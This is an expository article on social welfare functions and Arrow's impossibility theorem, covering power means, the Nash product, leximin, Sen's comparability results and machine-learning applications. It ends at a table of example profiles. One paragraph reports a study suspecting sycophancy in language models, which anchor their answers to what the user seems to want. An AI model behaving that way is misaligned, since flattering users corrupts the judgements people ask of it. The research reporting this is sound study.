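# Social welfare functions, and what it takes to improve a policy under all of them

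## What is a social welfare function, and how do the main ones differ?

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group based on its members' well-being. Economists introduced the idea in the 1930s because advice on taxes and prices depends on value judgements, and they wanted to state those judgements explicitly. These rules now also appear in machine learning, where one system often serves people whose interests conflict.

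A language model is a clear case. One model answers everybody, and its users want different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask how to fix a leaking tap. Ana wants a single line, while Ben wants to understand what he is doing. The model has no way to tell them apart, so both face the same odds of getting each answer. Three answers are possible:

| Answer | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
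| Single line | 8 | 4 |
| Full explanation | 2 | 6 |
| Single line, then the explanation | 7 | 6 |

Each entry is a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one person, by that person's own preferences. A *policy* is a probability distribution over outputs, here the three answers. Suppose the model currently gives the single line half the time and the full explanation the other half. Ana's expected utility is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, and Ben's is (4 + 6)/2 = 5. The list of everyone's utilities under a policy, here (5, 5), is its *utility profile*. The policy in use before a change is the *baseline policy*.

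The developer now considers two changes. Always giving the single line leads to the profile (8, 4), which raises the average from 5 to 6 but makes Ben worse off. Always giving the line followed by the explanation leads to (7, 6), which makes both users better off. The second change is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A policy is *Pareto efficient* when no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. Moving to a Pareto efficient policy is not always a Pareto improvement. The single-line policy is Pareto efficient, since any other mix of answers would make Ana worse off, but moving to it from the baseline is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes Ben worse off.

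Ana and Ben are both better off under (7, 6) than under (5, 5), so we can prefer it without a theory of fairness. Choosing between (7, 6) and (8, 4) requires one, because we have to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same point using the example of an excise tax in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably can leave everyone better off. But many different redistributions would do this, each favoring some people more than others, so society needs a criterion for choosing among them. Arrow also saw no reason to limit society to changes that injure nobody, unless one gives the status quo a special ethical standing.

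### Two meanings of the term

In a 1938 article, Abram Bergson described social welfare as a function of how much of each good each person consumes and how much labour each person supplies. According to Mongin's *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, Bergson assumed little more than that welfare rises with consumption, falls with labour, and respects people's own preferences. Given those assumptions, one can rewrite the function as W(U₁, …, Uₙ), where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n people and W rises whenever any one utility rises. Paul Samuelson used this form in his 1947 book *Foundations of Economic Analysis*.

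Arrow used the same name for a different function, which combines everyone's rankings of the possible outcomes into one ranking for society. Rankings carry less information than utilities. Ana's ranking puts the single line first, the combined answer second and the bare explanation last, but it doesn't show that she hardly minds the step from first to second and hates the step from second to third.

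Arrow knew that his social welfare function differed from Bergson's. He described his as, in effect, a method for choosing which Bergson function to apply, given people's values. He thought the formal difference unimportant, but Samuelson thought it very important. Arrow had proved that no rule of his kind meets a short list of plausible conditions. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his late friend, Samuelson complained that non-specialists had mistaken this for a proof against Bergson's function, a "quite different animal". He guessed that the confusion had kept Bergson from winning a Nobel Prize.

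Mongin is more critical of Samuelson. He argues that the important question was whether W compares one person's utility with another's, and that Samuelson affirmed this in one passage of his 1947 book and denied it in another. If W makes no such comparison, a version of Arrow's theorem applies to it. A Bergson–Samuelson function therefore escapes the theorem only if we can compare Ana's utilities with Ben's in some respect: their levels, the size of their gains, or at least their gains in proportion to what they had. This is a strong assumption, and every formula below makes some form of it. Arrow uses only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rankings may be easier to justify as the input to a voting method than to a method for evaluating welfare.

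From here on, "social welfare function" has the meaning of Bergson and Samuelson, a function of utilities, except where the subject is Arrow's theorem.

### The main functions

Three profiles for the same three people are enough to set the best-known functions against each other:

X = (9, 5, 1), Y = (6, 5, 3), Z = (4, 4, 4).

None of these is a Pareto improvement on another. Each step towards equality helps the third person and hurts at least one of the others.

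The **average**, or utilitarian function, is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. For a fixed group, it gives the same ranking as the sum. The sums are 15, 14 and 12, so X ranks first. A unit of utility counts the same no matter who gains it or how much that person already has.

The **Nash product** is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem maximises a product of gains. The products are 45, 90 and 64, so Y ranks first. The rule depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving another's. Utilities must be positive, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

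The **minimum**, also called maximin, egalitarian or Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls), is the utility of the worst-off person. The minima are 1, 3 and 4, so Z wins, and the three standard rules so far each give a different winner for the same nine numbers.

**Leximin** can separate profiles that tie under the minimum. For example, (4, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 9) tie under the minimum, even though two people are much better off in the second and nobody is worse off. Leximin compares the lowest utilities first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on until some position differs. It therefore ranks (4, 6, 9) above (4, 4, 4), and it still ranks Z first among X, Y and Z. Leximin ranks profiles without assigning them numbers.

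The **power means** join these rules into one family with a single parameter p:

Mₚ(u) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p), for p other than 0.

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the Nash product and so ranks profiles the same way. As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as p goes to plus infinity, the maximum. Lowering p gives more weight to people with low utility. Z is worth 4 at every p, because equal utilities average to themselves. As p drops from 1 to 0 to −1, the value of Y falls from 4.67 to 4.48 to 4.29, while the value of X falls faster, from 5 to 3.56 to 2.29. X ranks highest when p is above about 0.70, Y when p is between there and about −2.5, and Z when p is lower still.

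The parameter also makes a practical difference. In *Fair Influence Maximization*, Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) used this family to choose which residents of Sitka, Alaska, should spread information about landslide risk through their social networks. Depending on the parameter, the gap between the best-reached and worst-reached communities was 4 per cent, with a 36 per cent loss of total reach, or 26 per cent, with a loss of only 5 per cent.

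The **generalized Gini functions** also run from the average to the minimum, but by another route. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest, multiply each by a weight that depends on its position, and add up:

W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. Equal weights give the sum, and a weight on the lowest position alone gives the minimum. With weights 3, 2 and 1, the three profiles score 22, 25 and 24, and Y wins narrowly. The same scores come out of running totals. For Y, the lowest utility is 3, the two lowest add up to 8, and all three add up to 14; and 3 + 8 + 14 = 25. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, rely on this second form. Working on recommender systems, which must be fair both to users and to the makers of the items on offer, they showed that suitable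 weights reach every policy that no other policy beats on these running totals. Sums of powers, the other usual choice, reach only some of them in general.

These functions take their name from the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. When the total is fixed, evenly falling weights such as 3, 2, 1 give the same ranking as the index. When the total varies, the two rankings can differ, and Do and Usunier warn that minimising the index can then lead to inefficient results. For example, the profile (2, 2, 2) has a Gini index of 0, but all three people would rather have Y.

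### Properties that separate them

A handful of properties account for most of the disagreement.

A function is *nondecreasing* if it never falls when someone's utility rises and nobody else's falls. All the functions above are nondecreasing. The average is also strictly increasing, because any such change raises it, whereas the minimum may stay the same.

A social welfare function is *symmetric* if it doesn't matter who has which utility, so that (9, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 9) count as equally good. All the functions above are also symmetric, although weighted versions exist in which some people count for more.

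*Inequality aversion* usually means the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It concerns transfers that take some utility from a better-off person and give the same amount to a worse-off one without reversing their order. The strict version, which Rahmattalabi and colleagues use, requires such a transfer to raise welfare, while the weak version requires only that welfare not fall. Moving 2 units in X from the first person to the third gives (7, 5, 3), which scores higher than X under the Nash product but the same under the average, so the average satisfies only the weak version. The principle doesn't settle how much loss is acceptable when the worse-off person gains less than the better-off person gives up, as in going from X to Y, where the first person gives up 3 units and the third receives only 2.

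A function is *separable* if people whose utility is the same in both outcomes do not affect the comparison. The second person has 5 in both X and Y, so under a separable function one can cross out both fives and compare (9, 1) with (6, 3), whatever that person's level. Generalized Gini functions are not separable unless all the weights are equal. Take the weights 3, 2, 1 again, and suppose two people would have either (1, 12) or (5, 5). If a third person has 20 either way, the scores are 47 and 45, so (1, 12) ranks higher. If the third person has 0 either way, the scores are 14 and 15, so (5, 5) ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on the utility of someone the choice does not affect. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since someone who cares about a person's position in the whole group may well want it.

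Finally, a function is *scale-independent* if multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number, as in switching from dollars to cents, doesn't change the ranking of profiles. Rahmattalabi and colleagues list a stronger condition, that adding the same number to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking either, but most of the power means fail it. For example, adding 10 to every entry of X, Y and Z changes the products to 3,135, 3,120 and 2,744, which makes X the Nash winner instead of Y. The Nash product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each person's utility. It doesn't need a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies all three products by 10 and keeps their order. The average needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every sum by the same amount. The minimum needs utility levels that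 are comparable between people, because it depends on who is worse off than whom. Adding 10 to the third person's utilities alone changes the minima of X, Y and Z to 5, 5 and 4, which moves Z from first to last. Generalized Gini functions with unequal weights need both comparable levels and a common unit.

| Function | Rises with every Pareto improvement | Strictly inequality-averse | Separable | Scale-independent |
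|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nash product (positive utilities) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | no | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Power mean, p below 1 (positive utilities) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized Gini | if all weights are positive | if each weight is smaller than the last | only with equal weights | yes |

Together these properties nearly determine the formula. With three or more people, a function that rises with every Pareto improvement and is symmetric, separable and continuous (small changes in utility never make its value jump) must rank profiles by a sum f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ), for some increasing f. Cousins (2021) sets out the argument in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, relying on older theorems by Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman.

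Scale independence then determines the form of f. The sum trades a little of one person's utility u against a little of another's utility v at the rate f′(u)/f′(v), the ratio of the slopes of f at the two levels. If doubling all utilities is to leave the ranking unchanged, this ratio can depend only on u/v. So f′(u) must be proportional to u^(p−1) for some p, which makes f a power of u or, at p = 0, the logarithm. A sum of powers ranks profiles as a power mean does, and a sum of logarithms ranks them as the Nash product does. The Pigou–Dalton principle also requires an extra unit to count for at least as much when it goes to someone who has less, so the slope of f may not increase, and p can be at most 1. Cousins also requires that doubling all utilities doubles the value and that a group in which everyone has 1 scores 1, which gives the exact formula for Mₚ.

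Two serious candidates lie outside the power means, so he goes a little far in calling them effectively the only reasonable family. Generalized Gini functions fail separability, as the bystander example showed. Leximin has every property in the table but is not continuous. For two people, it ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4), but it ranks any equal pair even slightly above 4, such as (4.001, 4.001), above (4, 9). The minimum belongs to the power-mean family only as a limit.

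The axioms don't determine p either. They allow any function from the average to ones arbitrarily close to the minimum, and X, Y and Z are each best under some function in that range. Some arguments favor particular values, such as John Harsanyi's derivation of the utilitarian sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk. Researchers have also tried to infer p from the choices that people and machines make.

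### Finding out which function someone holds

If a power mean describes a person's judgement at all, each choice they make between two profiles limits the possible values of p. If they pick Y over X, their p is below about 0.70. If they also pick Y over Z, it is above −2.5. Choices between more pairs narrow the range further.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, worked out how many such examples a learner needs. Their motivating example was officials who opened and closed schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic, presumably with some idea of the public good. If the official states a welfare value for each option, and everyone's weight in the decision is known, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of people affected. If the official only says which of two options is better, it grows with the logarithm of that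 number, because with more people the better option can switch more times as p changes. If the learner must also work out each person's weight, the number of examples needed rises to about d log d for d people. When a quarter of the answers are wrong at random, the bound on the number of comparisons is four times as high.

Learning a welfare function is possible in principle, but the experiments are a weaker test of this than they may look, because they used simulated welfare judgements. Pardeshi and colleagues took realistic utilities from a food-donation charity, where earlier researchers had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, value hundreds of possible recipient organisations. They then simulated the welfare judgements from values of p that they had chosen, so the experiments did not estimate anyone's actual welfare function. Their algorithm came close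 to the true values when it had plenty of data and little noise. With comparisons alone, the estimates of p varied more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was +1.62, probably because a change in p alters fewer verdicts on the negative side. This is awkward because strong concern for the worst-off corresponds to negative values of p, while any p above 1 violates Pigou–Dalton.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, put the questions to four language models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout). Their dilemmas concern harms to groups instead of benefits, which reverses the scale. For harms, p = 1 still means adding up, but aversion to inequality now means a p above 1, and p = ∞ means looking only at whoever suffers most. Cousins shows that minimising such a measure of harm is equivalent to maximising a power mean of utilities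 only in the utilitarian and worst-off cases. The method resembles a binary search. It presents two outcomes that the lower and upper halves of the remaining range of p rank differently, discards the half that conflicts with the model's choice, and repeats. It needed ten queries or fewer on average and never more than 25.

The search is fast, but its result depended on where it started. In a disaster-relief scenario, searches that began at p = 1 ended near p = 1 for all four models, and searches that began at p = ∞ tended to end at a more egalitarian value. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to want, and suggest putting some random dilemmas first to break the anchoring. A more basic problem is that a procedure that keeps discarding half of a range will always end at some number, whether or not the answers come from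 a stable p. Agreement between searches from different starting points would have been evidence that these models have a stable social welfare function, but the searches did not agree.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) observed how language models allocate benefits instead of asking them to compare outcomes. Each of 20 models distributed a long series of mathematics and reading tasks among 12 smaller language models of very unequal ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like getting a paid job. Giving tasks to the strongest recipients raised the group's output per unit of cost, while spreading them around lowered inequality, as measured by the Gini index. Most of the 20 models concentrated the tasks heavily, and Shi and colleagues conclude that they lean utilitarian. This leaning was easy to shift. Limits on answer length made allocations more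 unequal, and threats or temptations in the prompt made them more equal.

The label "utilitarian" is doubtful here. If a task is the benefit, the sum of benefits is about the same however the model assigns the tasks, so a utilitarian who cared about the recipients would be indifferent. The models favoured output, but they were not very good at producing it. The most productive model scored 69 on the efficiency measure, while a simple rule that gave tasks to the recipients with the best record so far scored 122. On the combined score, which multiplies efficiency by one minus the Gini index, assigning tasks at random beat 15 of the 20 models. Some of the inequality may come from poor record-keeping rather than any view about welfare, since the models were shown only the three most recent rounds.

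### An early use with a language model

Researchers can also build a social welfare function into a system instead of searching for a hidden one. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, did this at DeepMind with a model of 70 billion parameters. More than 3,000 people in the United Kingdom, in small groups, wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model was given a group's opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model, a learned function that scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer, then estimated how much each member would agree with each draft, given that member's own opinion. A social welfare function combined the members' scores, and the draft with the highest value went back to the group. The function was the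 power mean, written with the parameter α = 1 − p, so that α = 0 gives the average and α = ∞ gives the minimum.

When the system used the average, groups preferred its statements to those of the same model with prompting alone more than 70 per cent of the time, and participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another member 65 per cent of the time. But when Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the Nash product and the minimum in a separate experiment, they found no reliable sign that the choice of function had the intended effect. Statements chosen for the highest minimum did not please the least satisfied member more than the other statements did. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what was intended, with statements chosen by the average scoring higher on the minimum.

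Bakker and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to the fact that choosing drafts by average agreement already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The drafts may also have involved few trade-offs between group members. The three functions rank X, Y and Z differently because every move from one to another helps somebody at somebody else's expense. If one of 16 drafts suits every member at least as well as the other 15 do, it ranks first, or ties for first, under all three functions.

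## Can a social ranking be built from people's rankings alone?

The average, the Nash product and the minimum all require some comparison of one person's utility with another's. In the 1930s many economists came to doubt that anyone can make such comparisons. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces the doubt to Lionel Robbins, who wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". People's rankings seem to avoid this problem, because Ana can tell us that she prefers one answer to another without anybody measuring her feelings against Ben's.

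### Majorities can run in a circle

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third user, Cleo, rank three options:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. No option is best, because for each one, two of the three people prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

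If the group votes in rounds, the order of the rounds decides the result. If A faces B first and the winner then faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins. Each person's own ranking is consistent, so the problem must come from how majority voting combines them. Arrow asked whether any other rule does better.

### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives Arrow's conditions in their now-standard form. They apply to any rule that turns everyone's rankings into a ranking for society.

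- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences society follows in every case, whatever the others want.
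- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how society ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Independence is the least obvious of the five, and the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, shows what it excludes. With four candidates, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. This also suggests a reason to want independence, since the first voter could have moved B down dishonestly to make A win. Borda is said to have replied to this complaint that he meant his scheme for honest people.

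Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions, because any rule that meets the other four violates non-dictatorship. With only two options, majority preferences cannot form a circle, and majority voting meets every condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to every change of vote that could break a tie.

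### Why only a dictator is left

D'Antoni's proof in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (2024) relies on little more than the Condorcet cycle. The outline below leaves ties aside.

Suppose a rule meets all the conditions except perhaps nondictatorship. A group *wins* on a pair of options if society ranks the group's preferred option higher whenever all its members prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other. Independence guarantees that people's rankings of other options don't affect this.

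The first step is to show that a group that wins on one pair of options wins on every pair. Suppose a group wins when it prefers A to B. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, and let everyone else rank them B, C, A. Society puts A above B because the group wins, and B above C because everyone agrees. To avoid a circle, it must also put A above C, which only the group wants. So the group also wins when it prefers A to C. A similar argument replaces the first option in the pair, and repeating the two arguments covers every pair. Therefore, if a group does not win, the rest of the people do.

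*Step 2: the smallest winning group has one member.* By weak Pareto, everyone together wins, so with finitely many people there must be a smallest winning group. Suppose it had two or more members. Split it into two parts, give one part Ana's ranking and the other Cleo's, and give everyone outside the group Ben's. The whole group prefers A to B, so society does too. Only Cleo's part prefers C to B, and it is too small to win, so society puts B above C. Only Ana's part prefers A to C, and it is also too small, so society puts C above A. These three preferences form Condorcet's circle, which the social ordering condition forbids.

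*Step 3: that member is a dictator.* Suppose Ana wins alone against everyone else. She would not be a dictator if some group without her could also win. Let that group rank the options B, C, A, let Ana rank them C, A, B, and let anyone left over rank them C, B, A. Society puts A above B because Ana wins, B above C because the other group wins, and C above A because everyone agrees. This is a circle again, so no group without Ana wins, and society always sides with her.

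D'Antoni also counts the more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways of turning three people's strict rankings of three options into a strict social ranking. Independence and weak Pareto leave eight candidate rules. One is majority voting, and another sides with the minority unless everybody agrees. Three more each contradict one particular person unless everybody agrees. All five produce a circle for some set of rankings, and the remaining three are dictatorships.

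The proof fails for an infinite population, which may have no smallest winning group. Bonifacio (2026) proves the theorem differently in *Dictatorial profiles* and also finds that, with infinitely many people, the conditions need not produce an individual dictator.

### Ways out that stay close to rankings

Some sets of rankings never lead to a circle. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as room temperatures, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd, with the median voter's favourite on top. Ana, Ben and Cleo do not fit this pattern. Of any three options on such a line, the middle one is never anyone's last choice, but each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice. Real groups fit the pattern on some questions but not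 others.

People could instead grade each option, for example as "good" or "poor", and the options could be ranked by their median grade. This method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left it out. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. Relying on a shared standard therefore involves the kind of comparison between people that Robbins rejected.

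### Utility numbers do not help by themselves

Replacing rankings with utilities, which also measure how strongly people feel, does not remove the impossibility if different people's utilities cannot be compared. Amartya Sen proved this in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary. We can multiply all of Ana's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and they still describe the same preferences, including her preferences between gambles. If nothing links her scale to Ben's, we can do the same to his utilities using different numbers, and a sensible social ranking shouldn't change.

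The sum fails this test. In the tap example, the single line was worth 8 to Ana and 4 to Ben, and the line followed by the explanation was worth 7 and 6, so the longer answer wins by 13 to 12. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3, the single line wins by 28 to 27, though neither user's preferences have changed. Ana gains 1 from the single line and Ben loses 2, so the order flips once her scale grows by more than a factor of 2 relative to his.

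Sen's proof shows that every other rule runs into problems too. Suppose option A is worth 9 to Cleo and option B is worth 1. Dividing by 8 and adding 7/8 turns these numbers into 2 and 1. Her preference now looks milder, but both pairs of numbers describe it equally well. For any two options, then, we can learn from the numbers only which one each person prefers. With a third option, C, we could meaningfully say that Cleo's step from B to A is four times her step from C to B, but independence forbids using a third option to compare A and B. The rule therefore has only rankings to work with, and Arrow's theorem applies as before. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) sets out this argument formally and adds that even choosing the dictator requires comparisons between people.

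A common fix is to put everyone on the same scale by giving each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. With the three answers about the tap, the combined answer then scores 1.83 in total and the single line scores 1. If we add a fourth answer, worth 2 to Ana and −14 to Ben, nobody wants it, but it widens Ben's scale, and the single line now scores 1.9 while the combined answer scores 1.83. The fix therefore violates independence. It also assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone, which is itself a comparison between people, though the formula makes this easy to overlook.

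### What each kind of comparison makes possible

Sen's framework lets us ask exactly how much comparison a rule needs. For each kind of comparison, we list the changes of scale that preserve it and keep only the rules whose rankings stay the same under those changes. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results for comparisons of levels and of gains.

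**Comparable levels** mean that we can say whether Ana is better off than Ben, but not by how much. We may then apply any common increasing function to everyone's utilities. The profile X = (9, 5, 1) has a larger sum than Y = (6, 5, 3), 15 to 14. After we replace every utility by its square root, Y has the larger sum, 6.42 to 6.24. Y has the larger minimum both times. According to Roberts, a rule that uses only levels and treats people symmetrically must judge each outcome by one fixed position, such as the lowest or the second-lowest utility. If worse-off people must also count for at least as much as better-off ones, that position is the lowest, which gives maximin. Leximin also needs only levels, and it uses the higher positions only to break ties.

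If **gains are comparable**, we can say whether Ana gains more from a change than Ben loses. Everyone's welfare is measured in the same unit, but each person's scale may have its own zero. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, in this case, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums. If the rule must also treat people symmetrically, only the unweighted sum meets the conditions.

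A shared unit requires us to know the sizes of people's gains and losses, not just their order. Suppose we know only that Ana gains more than Ben loses, and that Ben loses more than Cleo loses. Changes of +5, −2 and −1 fit this description and raise the sum, but changes of +5, −4 and −3 also fit it and lower the sum. Roberts points out that we can work out the sizes only by comparing them with differences in utility between other options. He proves that if independence also forbids these comparisons, Arrow's other conditions leave only rules that add up the utilities of two people and ignore everyone else.

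**Comparable proportional gains** are enough for the Nash product. Each person's scale must have a meaningful zero, but people don't have to share a unit. In bargaining, zero is usually what each person gets if the talks fail. Economists often call this kind of measurement a ratio scale, but Roberts uses the term for a case in which people also share a unit, where every power mean passes the test.

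| What is comparable | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a separate zero and unit for each person | only dictatorships, given Arrow's other conditions |
| Levels | the same increasing function for everyone | minimum, leximin |
| Gains | a separate zero for each person, with a common unit | sum |
| Proportional gains | a separate unit for each person, with a fixed zero | Nash product |
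| Levels and gains | the same shift and the same unit for everyone | all of the above except the Nash product, and generalized Gini functions |

Even the last row is restrictive. Suppose someone judges (8, 14) to be exactly as good as (10, 10). Halving all the utilities and adding 5 leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), so (9, 12) must also be exactly as good as (10, 10). Doubling and subtracting 10 shows the same for (6, 18). Roberts concludes that such a rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. A rule that does so needs a fixed reference point, such as a utility level that counts as poverty.

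### The Pareto criterion needs no comparison

The change from (5, 5) to (7, 6) is a Pareto improvement, and it remains one however we rescale each person's utilities. If we triple Ana's, the change is from (15, 5) to (21, 6), which still makes both users better off. The Pareto criterion depends only on each person's own ranking. As Sen recounts, this is why it became the one basic test of social improvement in the "new welfare economics" of the 1940s, after economists had given up comparing utilities between people.

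The Pareto criterion also meets Arrow's conditions, apart from the requirement to compare every pair of options. It ranks none of the options for Ana, Ben and Cleo, because someone objects to every move, and so it produces no cycle. In large groups, it will often leave options unranked unless people's preferences are closely aligned. If ten people each chose between two options by tossing a coin, the chance that they all agreed would be 1 in 512.

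We could fill the gaps by treating unranked options as ties, but then two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose only Ben and Cleo are choosing. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so both pairs tie, yet both prefer C to A, so C ranks above A. Allan Gibbard examined all the rules that allow this while keeping Arrow's other conditions. He found that each has a group whose unanimous preference always prevails and whose members can each block any strict social preference they oppose. The group can be a single person, which is Arrow's dictatorship, or everybody, as under the Pareto criterion.

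The Pareto criterion also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Taking a little money from Peter to give to Paul is not a Pareto improvement, and neither is the reverse, because in each case one of them would be against it. We can't tell from their rankings alone which of them needs the money.

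### Partial comparability

Sen (1970) wrote in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that economists had concentrated on two extremes, full comparability of people's welfare and none. Everyday judgements usually fall between them. Sen's example is the burning of Rome. We cannot precisely measure Nero's pleasure against a single Roman's suffering, but we have little trouble believing that all the other Romans together lost more than he gained.

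Suppose a change gives Ana +5 and Ben −1, each on their own scale. To add these numbers, we need a weight for each person that converts their scale into a common unit. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is w, the weighted sum changes by 5 − w, so it rises if Ben's weight is less than five times Ana's.

We may be able to tell whether the change is an improvement without knowing w exactly. If we know the relative weights within a factor of 3, then w lies between 1/3 and 3, and the sum rises by at least 2, so the change is a sure gain. If we know them only within a factor of 10, then w lies between 0.1 and 10, and the change in the sum lies between +4.9 and −5, so we can't tell whether it is a gain. With no bound on w, a large enough weight on Ben can outweigh any gain to Ana, however small his loss, so only Pareto improvements are certain.

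The same reasoning works for any number of people. Let G be the total of all gains and L the total of all losses, each measured on the person's own scale, and suppose we know the weights within a factor of k. In the worst case every loser has k times the weight of every gainer, so the change is a sure gain exactly when

G > k × L.

At k = 1, this is the ordinary sum, which ranks every pair of outcomes. As k grows, more pairs become undecided, but no ranking reverses. In the limit, only the Pareto criterion remains. If a thousand people gain 1 each and one person loses 50, the gains are 20 times the losses. This change fails the Pareto criterion because one person loses, but anyone who believes that the weights differ by less than a factor of 20 can approve it.

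Choosing k requires a judgement about people, which the mathematics can't supply. Later researchers have tried to ground it in simpler judgements. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) lets a person's weight vary with how strongly they feel about the choice, and also arrives at a nested series of incomplete rankings. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) starts from whatever comparisons of gains people are willing to make, such as that one person's recovery from an illness is worth more than another's slightly better lunch. Under one of its rankings, a change counts as an improvement only if the total rises for every set of utilities that fits those comparisons. This seems more honest than choosing a single number for k, but the ranking can only be as definite as the comparisons behind it.

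Roberts describes estimating the weights and ranking outcomes by the expected sum. This decides every case, but the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose Ana gains 5, Ben loses 1, and Ben's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 10 times Ana's. If we fix Ana's weight at 1, the expected change in the sum is (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, a loss. If we fix Ben's at 1, so that Ana's is 1 or 0.1, it is (4 − 0.5)/2 = +1.75, a gain, even though the facts and probabilities are the same. An incomplete ranking avoids this problem because it requires the result to hold for every weight in the range.

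Even a tight bound on the weights shows only whether the sum rises. Suppose the change takes Ana from 10 to 15 and Ben from 2 to 1, and their levels are also comparable. The sum rises but the minimum falls, so someone who judges by the worst-off person will reject the change even if everyone agrees that the weights are equal.

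## What must a change do to count as better under every social welfare function?

Sen's bounds on the weights help people who agree to add up utilities but disagree about how much each person's utility should count. They don't settle the dispute between someone who maximises average utility and someone who looks only at the worst-off person. A change that ranked at least as high as the baseline under every social welfare function would avoid both disputes, because nobody would have to choose a function first.

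A planner's aims are rarely precise enough to single out one social welfare function, as Foster, Majumdar and Mitra note in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* (1990), so economists often look for comparisons on which every admissible function agrees. Adding a function to the admissible class can only rule out changes, so a larger class makes a stricter test.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan have the baseline profile (2, 4, 6, 8), and four changes are possible:

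| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5.25 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5.25 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 6.25 |

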